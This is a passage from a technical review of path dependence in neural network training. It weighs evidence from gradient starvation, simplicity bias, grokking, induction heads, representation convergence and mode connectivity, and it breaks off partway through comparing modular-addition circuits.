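Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term "gradient starvation". They analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Every example of one class contains a feature $x_1$, and a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contain a second feature $x_2$. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly a hidden unit responds to the two features, and $z$ is the weight going out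 of that unit, the two responses grow at the rates

$$\alpha'=\frac{\lambda z}{1+e^{z(\alpha+\beta)}}+\frac{(1-\lambda)z}{1+e^{z\alpha}},\qquad \beta'=\frac{\lambda z}{1+e^{z(\alpha+\beta)}}$$

Growth in $\alpha$ enlarges the denominator in the second equation and slows the growth of $\beta$. Suppose training stops once the network is at least 99.99 per cent confident on every example of the class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that its confidence on an input containing only $x_2$ is then at most 72 per cent if $x_2$ appeared in one example in ten, and at most 52 per cent if it appeared in one in a hundred.

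Rarity alone would not produce so large a gap. With $z$ fixed at 1, a network learning only $x_2$, from the same tenth of the examples and for the same time, would reach about 99.9 per cent. But the proof rests on strong assumptions, including that a straight boundary separates the classes and that each hidden unit starts out responding to only one class.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues then looked for the effect in photographs of cats and dogs. They brightened every dog picture, darkened every cat picture, and trained an ordinary deep network on the result. It scored 100 per cent on test pictures altered in the same way and 43.2 per cent on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing if the test set has equal numbers of cats and dogs. They conclude that the network used only brightness because it was present in every picture, while cues such as whiskers were much less frequent.

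The result clearly shows that the network relied on brightness, but it does not establish that gradient starvation was the cause, because the experiment did not measure the gradients reaching other features. A network that had weakly learned the shapes of cats and dogs, but gave more weight to brightness, could also score close to chance on the unaltered photographs.

### Units that pass no gradient

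Hebbar and Hubinger's phrase "kill gradients" might also suggest a different problem, in which ReLU units become inactive. For hidden unit $i$ of a network with one hidden layer, with incoming weights $u_i$ and outgoing weight $v_i$, gradient descent changes the incoming weights in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\; y\,v_i\,\sigma'(u_i\cdot x)\,x$$

Here $\sigma'$ is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when the unit's total input is positive and 0 when it is negative. Starvation makes the first factor small. When the unit is inactive, $\sigma'$ is zero, so the example has no effect on the unit's incoming weights, however large the error is.

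Tachet des Combes and colleagues mapped the starting weights that lead to this failure. A unit that starts out inactive on every example never receives an update. A unit can also start active but with an outgoing weight of the wrong sign, so that its activity lowers the margin. Gradient descent then reduces the unit's activity while moving the outgoing weight toward the right sign. The unit recovers and learns the task if the weight changes sign before the activity reaches zero; otherwise it stops learning. When this happens to the only unit available for a class, the network keeps giving that class a probability of 50 per cent, and the residual stays at 0.5.

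A dead unit cannot learn from the large errors that remain, whereas a starved unit could learn but has almost no error to learn from. Unlucky starting weights are enough to make a unit dead, even if the network has learned no other feature. In a deeper network, changes in lower layers may make the unit active again.

A gate that scales down part of a network can have a similar but partial effect. *When Hidden States Drift* (2026) describes a small language model that drafts text for a larger one to check. One branch of the small model started from well-trained weights and another from random ones, and a learned gate controlled how much the random branch contributed. The gate closed early, which also scaled down the gradient reaching the random branch. It then reopened slowly and noisily, from 0.02 to 0.10. The well-trained branch had a head start, but the immediate cause of the weak gradient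 was the gate, not a small residual.

### Starvation in the linearised regime

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the idea a formal definition. They work in the linearised regime, the approximation for very wide networks in which the output is a linear function of the weights. Measuring weights and outputs from their starting values, they write the outputs on all training examples as

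$$\hat{y}=\Phi_0\theta$$

The matrix $\Phi_0$ has one row per example and one column per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the network's output on that example changes with that weight at the start of training. In this regime $\Phi_0$ hardly changes, so the network only learns how much to use features it already has.

To define those features, Pezeshki and colleagues multiply each row of $\Phi_0$ by its example's label and take the singular value decomposition,

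$$Y\Phi_0 = USV^{\top}$$

where $Y$ is the diagonal matrix of labels. This splits the table into independent patterns. Feature $j$ is a direction in weight space, given by row $j$ of $V^{\top}$. It has a strength $s_j$, and column $j$ of $U$ gives its weight in each example. The network's response to the features is $z = U^{\top}Y\hat{y}$, so $z_j$ adds up the margins of the examples, each multiplied by the weight of feature $j$ in it.

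Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the response to $j$ at the end of training:

$$\frac{dz_j^{*}}{d(s_i^{2})}<0$$

The paper has $z_i^*$ here instead of $z_j^*$. This must be a typo, because the printed version would not involve feature $j$, and the theorem that follows is about the response to one feature when the other becomes stronger.

The loss in this analysis includes weight decay, a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, which gives training a finite end point. At that point the responses are

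$$z^{*}=\frac{1}{\lambda}S^{2}U^{\top}\alpha^{*}$$

where $\alpha_i^*$ is the residual $1/(1+e^{m_i})$ of example $i$. The final response to a feature thus depends on the errors left on the examples that contain it.

Theorem 2 covers two examples and two features, with

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{1-\delta^2} & -\delta\\ \delta & \sqrt{1-\delta^2}\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\delta$ is small and positive. The first feature belongs mostly to the first example but also appears faintly in the second. When its strength rises, it supplies more of the second example's margin and lowers the residual there. The second feature learns mainly from that example, so it ends up weaker. There is an opposing effect through the first example, but it is smaller whenever $s_1^2>s_2^2$, and under that condition the theorem states that $dz_2^*/d(s_1^2)<0$.

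Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with two examples and a stronger coupling of $\delta=0.6$. They hold $s_2$ at 2 and raise $s_1$ from 2 to 6. Solving their equations with $\lambda=1$ gives a response to the first feature that rises from 1.46 to 3.62 and a response to the second that falls from 0.21 to 0.16. This meets the definition of starvation, although the second feature keeps about three quarters of its response.

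The theorem covers only part of the phenomenon. Its proof keeps only first-order terms in $\delta$, and the paper states without proof that the same reasoning extends to more than two features. The regularised loss also has a single minimum in this regime, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the final network depends on its training history.

Another problem is how the theory defines a feature. In the road-sign data, colour and shape agree on every training picture, so the decomposition produces only one pattern, a mixture of the two. The claim that colour starves shape therefore can't be stated in the theory's terms. The theory applies when the two features vary separately across the training examples, as they usually do in real photographs.

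### Spectral decoupling

The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues propose, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs:

$$\sum_i\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\hat{y}_i}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat{y}\rVert^{2}$$

To see why it helps, they rewrite training as a process that adjusts the residuals $\alpha$ directly. With weight decay, at a learning rate of $\eta$, the residuals follow

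$$\dot\alpha=\eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,US^{2}U^{\top}\alpha\right)$$

The matrix $US^2U^{\top}$ mixes the examples together, so a strong feature that fits one example changes the residuals of others. In terms of the features, the output penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert SV^{\top}\theta\rVert^2$, which penalises each direction in proportion to its squared strength. This introduces a factor of $S^{-2}$ that cancels the $S^2$, leaving

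$$\dot\alpha=\eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}-\frac{1}{\lambda}\alpha\right)$$

Each residual now changes independently of the others. In the two-example problem above, the ratio of the responses to the two features is 7 to 1 for any value of $s_1$. Under weight decay, the ratio is also 7 to 1 when the features are equally strong, but it rises to about 23 to 1 when $s_1$ is 6.

A network can increase its margin on an example by relying more on a feature it already uses or by using a new one. Relying more on the familiar feature also raises the outputs on all the other examples that have it, which increases the penalty. Without a penalty, a larger margin always lowers the logistic loss.

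This result has two limits that matter for path dependence. First, the uncoupled equations describe the rewritten problem, which Pezeshki and colleagues note may follow a different trajectory from ordinary training, although it reaches the same end point. Second, the penalty cannot separate two features that agree perfectly. In the road-sign model above, it would stop the margin from growing, but colour would still contribute nine times as much as shape.

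### Experiments with the penalty

Pezeshki and colleagues ran all their experiments on ordinary networks, outside the linearised regime. The simplest used two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes with a gap of 0.1. After this shift, the network relied only on the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a different optimiser did not restore the curve, but spectral decoupling did.

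This experiment fits the starvation account well, because a small shift in the data removed the errors that had made the second coordinate useful. The network could represent a curved boundary, since it had learned one when the crescents overlapped.

Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green, and the network has to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network that recognised every digit correctly would score 75 per cent. Colour agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time in one half of the training data and 80 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test data. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7 per cent on the test data, and one trained with the penalty scored 68.4 per cent. An ordinary network trained on greyscale digits scored 73.0 per cent.

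Pezeshki and colleagues also checked which features the networks had learned. On blank pictures that contained only the misleading colour, the ordinary network and the one trained with the penalty both scored 9.4 per cent, so both had learned colour. The ordinary network was almost completely confident in these answers, and the penalised network was much less confident. When the pictures also contained digits, the score rose to 23.9 per cent for the ordinary network and 67.2 per cent for the penalised one. The penalty had let shape outweigh colour without removing colour from the network. Adding digits also helped the ordinary network, so it too had learned something about shape.

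The ordinary network's low score is weak evidence for starvation, however, because colour predicts the training labels better than the digit's shape does. Colour is right about 85 per cent of the time overall, and shape 75 per cent. A network that had fully learned both features would therefore still follow colour whenever the two disagreed, and would score 10 per cent on the test. The penalty gave shape more weight than the training data justify, so it must have done more than restore a starved feature.

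Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the settings by looking at results on the test environment. They say this is not legitimate in general and that the results show only that the penalty can control which features a network learns. The search led them to switch the penalty on at step 450. They observe that ordinary overfitting begins at about that step, so it might be possible to choose when to switch the penalty on without using the test data.

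A more realistic test uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and asks a network to tell blond hair from dark hair. Blond men make up only 0.85 per cent of the training pictures, so a network can do well on average by using gender as a guide to hair colour. The penalty raised accuracy on blond men, the worst group, from 40.35 per cent with ordinary training to 83.24 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 94.61 to 91.64 per cent.

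The penalty used on CelebA pulls the outputs towards a chosen target, whereas the one in the theory pulls them towards zero. Each class has its own target and strength, and Pezeshki and colleagues tuned these four numbers for the best accuracy on the worst group, which requires group labels. One hair colour is also more than five times as common as the other in the data, and separate targets can compensate for that. Some of the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with starvation.

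The same paper reports that the penalty made image classifiers harder to fool with small, deliberate distortions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy on distorted pictures rose from 30.1 to 67.7 per cent, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed almost the same. Here too, the experimenters chose the penalty's strength partly by checking accuracy on distorted pictures.

### Is simplicity the real cause?

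Starvation explains why a second feature gets little signal, but not which feature the network learns first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argue that it learns the simplest one first, meaning the one whose decision boundary has the fewest pieces. They built artificial data in which every feature predicts the label perfectly but some need more complicated boundaries. For instance, one feature needs a single threshold, while in others the classes alternate across five or seven bands.

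The networks that Shah and colleagues trained used only the simplest feature. Scrambling all the complex features left the ranking of examples unchanged, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. This held even with 249 complex features and one simple one. In another data set, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and four standard image classifiers made no use of the photograph. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the banded data, the same kinds of network learned the complex features and reached 100 per cent accuracy with no additional examples.

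The last result is what we would expect from gradient starvation, because the networks had enough capacity and data to learn the complex features and failed to only when an easier one was present. Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a small network trained with the hinge loss. The weights on the complex feature barely move from their starting values before that network solves the task.

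A further experiment is harder to explain this way. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature uninformative on 10 per cent of the examples, so it could predict the label only 95 per cent of the time, while each complex feature still predicted it perfectly. The examples that the simple feature could not classify should have kept a large residual and pushed the networks towards the complex features. Yet the networks still did not use those features. They scored about 95 per cent on new data and between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent on the training data, which suggests that they had memorised most of the difficult examples instead of using the complex features to classify them.

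Shah and colleagues also found that averaging several independently trained networks did not help, because they all relied on the same simple feature. A feature can therefore be starved without any difference between seeds. Most of the evidence comes from artificial or partly artificial data because, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, no general and rigorous definition of a feature exists for natural data.

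### Is it a preference for large margins?

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. When a linear model can fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1. They argue that this solution favours shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

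In their example, one input always equals the label, and a second input, the shortcut, agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time but is ten times as large. The other 298 inputs are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data but less than 40 per cent on a test where the shortcut was usually wrong. It still scored below 50 per cent on that test after 50,000 passes through the training data, when its training loss was about $10^{-9}$.

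This happens because the shortcut needs smaller weights. Relying on the perfect input takes a weight of 1, while the shortcut input is ten times as large and needs a weight of only 0.1. The shortcut gets some examples wrong, but the model can correct these by using their noise to identify them. If the noise vectors did not overlap, correcting $k$ exceptions in $d$ dimensions would add about $4k/d$ to the sum of squared weights. With 10 exceptions and 300 dimensions, the sum for the shortcut and its corrections is about 0.14, compared with 1 for the perfect input alone.

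On this account, the exceptions supply plenty of gradient, but the network can fit them most easily by memorising them. This matches what Shah and colleagues saw with the unreliable simple feature, which starvation alone does not predict. A preference for the max-margin solution is also a preference for one fixed end point, so this explanation does not require the outcome to depend on which feature the network learned first.

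Puli and colleagues add that Pezeshki and colleagues' theory cannot explain why spectral decoupling works in their own example, because the example violates one of the theory's assumptions. The cancellation that uncouples the equations also requires as many independent features as training examples, and here there are 300 inputs and 1,000 training examples. Puli and colleagues instead attribute the method's success to its penalty on the outputs, which pushes all the margins towards the same value. With fewer inputs than training examples, only the perfect input can give every example an equal margin.

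The two accounts agree more than this criticism suggests. In the linearised theory, spectral decoupling also makes all the margins equal, because it gives every residual the same equation. The accounts differ over why ordinary training goes wrong. Neither fully covers large networks, because these can equalise the margins in many ways, including some that still use the shortcut.

Puli and colleagues also independently tested the penalty. Besides CelebA, they used Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, and CivilComments, where mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with toxic comments. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst group. They chose the settings using group labels in a validation set for the first pair of columns, and without group labels for the second.

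| Data set | Ordinary, group labels | Penalty, group labels | Ordinary, no group labels | Penalty, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8 | 81.4 | 57.5 | 70.3 |
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 80.5 | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| CivilComments | 60.1 | 69.9 | 60.7 | 67.8 |

The penalty helps in every case, including those without group labels, though each figure is an average over only two seeds. On CelebA with group labels, the improvement is about 9 points, far less than the 43 points that Pezeshki and colleagues reported. Most of the difference arises because the ordinary network scored higher here, at 72.8 per cent, after the experimenters tuned its learning rate and weight decay. Three other losses that discourage large margins did about as well as spectral decoupling. The penalty's success is therefore only weak evidence that starvation was the cause.

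### Transformers and networks with several kinds of input

Recent papers use the term "gradient starvation" for several different effects. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) uses it to describe gradients that shrink as they pass back through a very deep transformer, which does not involve one feature displacing another. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) uses it to describe language models trained on example answers, in which common words produce much larger gradients than the rare words that carry the meaning. This is nearly the reverse of the residual mechanism, in which examples the network has already learned produce small gradients.

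*Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) describes an effect closer to the original one. A transformer's attention divides a fixed total of 1 among the earlier words or symbols in a text, and the gradient for each one's score is proportional to its share. If a punctuation mark scores 6 points above the relevant variable, the variable's share is about 0.0025, and its gradient is scaled by the same factor. An early habit can therefore suppress a later one through the attention weights, even if the error on the task is still large.

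In a small transformer trained on artificial computer code, gradients for variable names stayed low while the loss was still high, then rose sharply. Blocking the gradients from symbols such as "=" and ";", or removing those symbols from the data, made the network learn the relations between variables sooner. These interventions are good evidence that learning the symbols competes with learning the relations, at least in a small model.

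The evidence from larger models is less specific to gradient starvation. Zhao and Du fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, to fill in missing variable names in Python code. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 33.5 to 34.3 per cent, and adding a loss that directed attention to the correct variable raised it to 36.2 per cent. But directing attention this way could help even if nothing had starved the relevant gradient.

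Networks that combine several kinds of input allow a more direct test of the residual mechanism, because gradients can be measured separately in each input's branch. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) reports these measurements for networks that learn from linked items with visual and other data. When all the information passed through shared layers, the gradient reaching the weaker, visual branch faded quickly. Giving the branches a route around those layers produced an initial burst of gradient, but it soon faded too. The paper attributes this later fading to the dominant input reducing the joint residual. Adding a loss that trained the inputs separately kept the visual gradient from fading. A fading gradient could also mean that the visual branch had nothing more to learn, so that branch's performance should also be tested by itself.

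## The case that the outcome is the same whatever the path

On the opposing view, the data, architecture and objective determine what a network becomes, and the training path hardly matters. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger call such an outcome overdetermined. One commenter on their post would bet on "nope, basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because training already replicates so well. The case rests on three reasons listed in the post: reorganisations late in training, a single "correct" representation and abundant low-loss paths.

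### Grokking

Hebbar and Hubinger describe a hypothetical training run that seems to have settled into one of two solutions until a new component forms late and destroys both. They speculate that a large model might develop "general intelligence circuitry" that replaces older circuits because it handles more cases per parameter. Grokking is the best-understood real example, though on a much smaller scale. In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly generalises.

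In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it repeatedly on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, with strong weight decay. It soon got every training pair right, but did not generalise to the other pairs until about the 10,000th pass through the data.

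The final network does the addition with angles. It turns $a$ and $b$ into positions on a circle with 113 equally spaced points, adds the two angles, and gives each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

The score is highest when $c$ is the correct answer, but with a single frequency $k$, some wrong answers score almost as high. With $k=14$, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right one. With $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. The network used five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues deleted these frequencies from its outputs, it did worse than chance, and when they deleted everything else, its loss fell by 70 per cent.

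Knowing the frequencies, they could track the circuit's growth through the run. For the first 1,400 passes, deleting the five frequencies made little difference to the training loss, because the network relied on memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, deleting them raised the training loss more and more, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was gradually moving from memorised answers to calculated ones. Test performance jumped only in the last phase, up to pass 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorising circuit.

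A behavioural check at pass 7,000 would have shown a network that only memorises, which was not true of the final network. An internal check could have been more accurate, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

All five seeds that Nanda and colleagues examined in this set-up ended with the same kind of algorithm, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extends the claim to a single abstract algorithm for the task. However, the frequencies and the time of the transition differed between seeds.

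### When a better circuit can take over

The usual explanation is that, with enough data, the addition algorithm fits the examples with smaller weights than memorising does, because memorising needs more weight for every additional example and the algorithm does not. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this account, which correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that already generalises goes back to memorising after further training on a much smaller data set. This is strong evidence for low path dependence on this task, because the network reverts to memorising even though it had already learned the better circuit.

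The two-route model from earlier shows what a takeover requires. Let the second route be twice as efficient, so that it contributes $2w_2^L$ to the output. With two weights per route and weight decay $\lambda$, the rates are

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=w_1(r-\lambda),\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=w_2(2r-\lambda)$$

Suppose $w_1$ starts at 0.2, $w_2$ starts at 0.001, and $\lambda=0.01$. The first route brings the output to 0.95 in about 3 units of time and stops growing once the residual falls to $\lambda$. At that residual, the second route still grows by 1 per cent per unit of time. It supplies half of the output after about 370 units and eventually replaces the first route. Without weight decay, the residual would go to zero and the first route would remain permanently.

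With three weights per route, the same starting values give a different result. Once the first route is in place, the second changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_2}{dt}=\lambda w_2\left(\frac{2w_2}{w_1}-1\right)$$

The more efficient solution's weight shrinks unless it is already more than half as large as $w_1$, so the solution is permanently lost if it starts too small. Efficiency makes the outcome independent of the path only if the better circuit can grow from a small start, some pressure favours it after the network fits the data, and training lasts long enough.

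The experimental results also depended on conditions. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation, and in a typical run without it the generalising circuit did not seem to form at all. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. Networks trained on only 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs were still memorising after 40,000 passes. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, changing the size of the starting weights can also induce or eliminate grokking.

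An early solution can matter even when training later replaces it. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, transformers learned to predict sequences from the statistics of their context. They first used the frequencies of single symbols, then switched abruptly to the correct solution, which uses the frequencies of pairs. The paper presents evidence that the simpler solution delayed the correct one. A run that stopped during the delay would keep the wrong solution.

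### Induction heads

Another commenter on the 2022 post cited induction heads as evidence against path dependence. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears earlier in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, the head attends to the word that followed "Mrs" the last time and makes "Dalloway" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each word, which word came before it.

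Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In multi-layer language models of every size, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. At the same time, the training loss had a visible bump, and the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The commenter added that the timing was similar across a range of sizes and architectures, though in his experience it was very sensitive to how a model encodes word positions.

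Later work made the timing more precise. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training steps before induction heads appear:

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

$B$ is the number of text chunks in a batch and $C$ is the length of each chunk in tokens (words or pieces of words). For chunks of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps with a batch of 16 and 780 steps with a batch of 512. Its predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed timing in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Adding model size to the formula did not improve the fit. In each of six configurations, the timing varied little across three seeds.

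These results are good evidence that ordinary text makes induction heads almost inevitable. When Aoyama and colleagues cut the chunks to 16 tokens or fewer, which leaves few repeated pairs to learn from, the heads never formed. Their predictable arrival on ordinary text fits better with the idea that the data determine the representation, because it doesn't show a late circuit wiping out an early one. The evidence also covers only one component. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on random repeated sequences, so two models can both have them and differ in everything else. In 2024, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues wrote in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that relatively little was known about the diversity of these heads.

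### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest argument that representations are overdetermined. It proposes that networks with different architectures, objectives and even kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of the world. If so, the choice of seed should matter even less.

They give three reasons. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation if one exists, and deep networks favour simple solutions. They also derive a common end point for an idealised learner that has to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Its best representation $f$ satisfies

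$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}+\text{constant}$$

The dot product of two observations' representations is large when the observations occur together more often than chance predicts. If each event in the world produced exactly one image and one caption, the images would co-occur at the same rates as their captions, and a vision model and a language model would arrive at the same table of similarities. The derivation shows that the two models share an optimum, but it assumes that training reaches it, which someone who believes in path dependence would dispute.

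To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues counted how many of an example's nearest neighbours were the same in two representations. If three out of ten were the same, the example scored 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. Better language models also agreed more closely with vision models on pictures and captions from Wikipedia, but the agreement reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

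They also limit the argument to systems that must do well at many tasks, and accept that a specialised system may use shortcuts "detached from reality". The road-sign classifier is specialised in this way. They acknowledge that convergence between good general models may also have a social cause, because researchers tend to build systems with similar aims on similar hardware.

By 2026 few researchers disputed that some convergence occurs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it overwhelming, but notes no consensus on what the representations converge to and inconsistent results across similarity measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested vision and language models with calibrated scores. Agreement on how examples relate to one another remained after calibration and generally grew with model capacity, but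 it was much weaker under stricter tests of whether the distances between examples match.

A more damaging result comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models were most alike in the layers that process the input, before they select an answer, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Untrained models had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The paper concludes that training makes representations more different, and that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture and data. The first conclusion depends heavily on CKA, which measures only large-scale geometry, so the figures do not show that untrained models share any useful features. Even so, a high CKA score is not enough to establish that training made two models converge.

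### Low-loss paths and reordered units

The third argument is geometric. Hebbar and Hubinger write that "paths are always abundant in high-dimensional spaces". A ridge may block the direct way between two solutions, but a network with millions of weights can move in so many directions that there is probably a way around. In grokking, for example, the network moved from memorising to calculating while its training loss stayed flat.

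A network will follow a path between two solutions only if something pushes it along. In grokking, weight decay provided that push. In the BERT experiments, Juneja and colleagues found easy curved paths between the two clusters, but most runs stayed in the cluster they had entered.

Entezari and colleagues went further and conjectured that most solutions SGD finds lie in a single basin, once one allows for the order of the hidden units. They could not refute it in extensive experiments. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) then gave practical methods for finding good reorderings. One method scores every pair of units, one from each network, by the similarity of their weights, and picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Because reordering one layer changes the incoming weights of the next, the method goes through the layers repeatedly until the pairing stops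 changing. It removed the barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

That success required a ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width. The methods worked less well on narrow networks and on networks early in training, and the paper includes a counterexample to the idea of a single basin. In *REPAIR* (2022), Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues found that blended networks also fail because their activations vary too little, and corrected this by rescaling the activations. Reordering and rescaling together removed 90 per cent of the barrier for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but only 74 per cent for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The remaining quarter could reflect real differences or an imperfect search. The successes are also hard to interpret, because Ito and colleagues nearly eliminated the barrier at the same 32-fold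 width without reordering any units.

### Gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) make the case without following any path, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. Imagine drawing weights at random, again and again, and keeping only the networks that fit the training data $S$. The chance that a surviving network computes the function $f$ is

$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

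where $P(f)$ is the chance that random weights compute $f$, and $P(S)$ is the chance that they fit the data at all. Random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, so this procedure favours simple solutions. Mingard and colleagues estimated these probabilities with a mathematical approximation and compared them with how often SGD arrived at each function. The two correlated closely, which suggests that SGD adds little preference of its own.

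If this held exactly, events early in training would not affect the outcome, but different seeds could still give different results. Suppose 90 per cent of the random networks that fit the road signs classify them by colour and 10 per cent by shape. One training run in ten would then produce a network that classifies by shape, whatever happened at the start of the run.

The main objection is that SGD, unlike such a sampler, has memory. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2020), Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas trained networks first on random labels and then on the correct ones. These networks fitted the correct labels but generalised poorly, whereas networks trained on the correct labels from the start generalised well. The sampler would treat both groups alike because their final data are the same. Adding regularisation largely restored generalisation, much as weight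 decay removes the memorising circuit in grokking. Mingard and colleagues' result is therefore better read as a description of ordinary runs from random weights than as evidence that no early intervention can have a lasting effect. A commenter on the 2022 post also pointed out that large systems do not use plain SGD, and that weight decay probably has a strong influence on which solutions their training favours.

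Mingard and colleagues treat two networks as the same function when they give the same answers on a test set that resembles the training data, so their comparison does not cover inputs unlike that data.

### Connected networks that disagree

The road-sign example shows how much this leaves out. Let a network's output be $a\cdot\text{colour}+b\cdot\text{shape}$, with both features coded as +1 or −1 as before. One network has $a=6$ and $b=0$, and another has $a=0$ and $b=6$. Everywhere on the straight line between them, $a+b=6$, so every training picture has a margin of 6, the loss is constant and the barrier is exactly zero. The two networks also give identical outputs on every training picture, so the CKA of their outputs is exactly 1. Yet they disagree on a blue octagon, where the first outputs −6 and the second outputs +6.

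## Are the alternative solutions really different?

The two road-sign networks show that the loss barrier and CKA can both miss a difference that matters. Researchers can also examine networks' circuits directly and compare what they compute. They have done this in most detail for modular addition, the task on which Nanda and colleagues explained grokking. One group found two quite different algorithms in networks trained on the same sums, but a second group re-examined two of those networks and concluded that they use the same algorithm.

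Unlike the road signs example, modular addition with a modulus of 59 has only 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, so a network that adds all of them correctly has no unfamiliar inputs left. Two such networks always give the same answers, so any difference between them is internal and falls outside the 2022 definition of path dependence. Internal differences are still relevant to the idea of stable ontologies.

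### Two ways to add on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. They use the name Clock for the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described, and report a second, the Pizza. Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. Modulo 12, with the lowest frequency, this circle is an ordinary clock face with the hours 30 degrees apart.

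For 8 + 6 the Clock adds 240 and 180 degrees to get 420, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. The network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, so it has to use the identity

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

and a similar one for the sine. Both require it to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A transformer could do this with attention, which multiplies the information from each position by a share that itself depends on the inputs.

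The Pizza instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210 degrees, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the rim. Other pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The midpoint for 1 + 1, for example, is on the opposite side, on the rim at 30 degrees. Each answer has its own line, and the part of the disc nearest to that line forms two opposite slices.

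To get the answer from the midpoint, the network has to double its angle. Doubling 210 degrees gives 420 and doubling 30 gives 60, so both ends of the line lead to 2. This step needs no multiplication of one input by the other, because

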